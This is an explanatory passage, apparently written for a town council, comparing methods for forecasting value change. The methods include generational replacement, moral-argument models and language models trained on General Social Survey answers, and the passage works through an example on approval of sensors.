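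Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee trained a language model on decades of answers to the General Social Survey. The model could estimate quite accurately how people would have answered a familiar question in a year when the survey left it out. It did considerably worse on questions that were missing from its training data altogether, as a question about a new technology would be.

Tests on past data are also easy to get wrong with language models, because a model that "predicts" opinion in 2021 may have been trained on text that reports it. For a fair test, researchers would have to record a trained model's forecast and then wait for the outcome, as Strimling's team did with its own method.

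### Have any of these methods predicted a value change?

| Method | Forecast made before the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement of generations (Inglehart) | Yes, in 1971 | The predicted shift occurred over 35 years, then slowed |
| Moral arguments (Strimling and colleagues) | Yes, for 60 opinions in 2021 | Right direction for 68%, slightly better than assuming no change |
| Cross-impact balances (de Wildt and Schweizer) | No, the study offers possible scenarios | – |
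| Agent-based model (Vetter) | No, the agents are imaginary | – |
| Tracing values in texts | No, it describes past changes | – |
| Language models | Not in the two projects above, which use past data | – |

Both successes depend on slow, steady pressures, which makes them less useful for the council's question. In eight years, a town replaces only about 13% of its adults. If 60% of the young and 20% of the old approve of sensors, replacement alone would raise approval by about 0.13 × 40 = 5 points. Approval of Stockholm's congestion charge rose 16 points within months of its introduction.

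The methods that allow for faster and stranger changes, such as the appearance of a new value, are the ones without a record of successful forecasts. This may be partly because they are newer, but it is also because their users have mostly wanted to explain how values change, and a model can do that well without predicting a date or a percentage.

The council could still use the successful methods as a baseline. If 40% of residents approve of sensors today and neither side has an argument advantage, the argument method would forecast 40% approval and the replacement method 45%. If approval turned out to be 65%, the council would know that something else had happened in those eight years, and it would probably be worth asking the families who had lived with the sensors what had changed.
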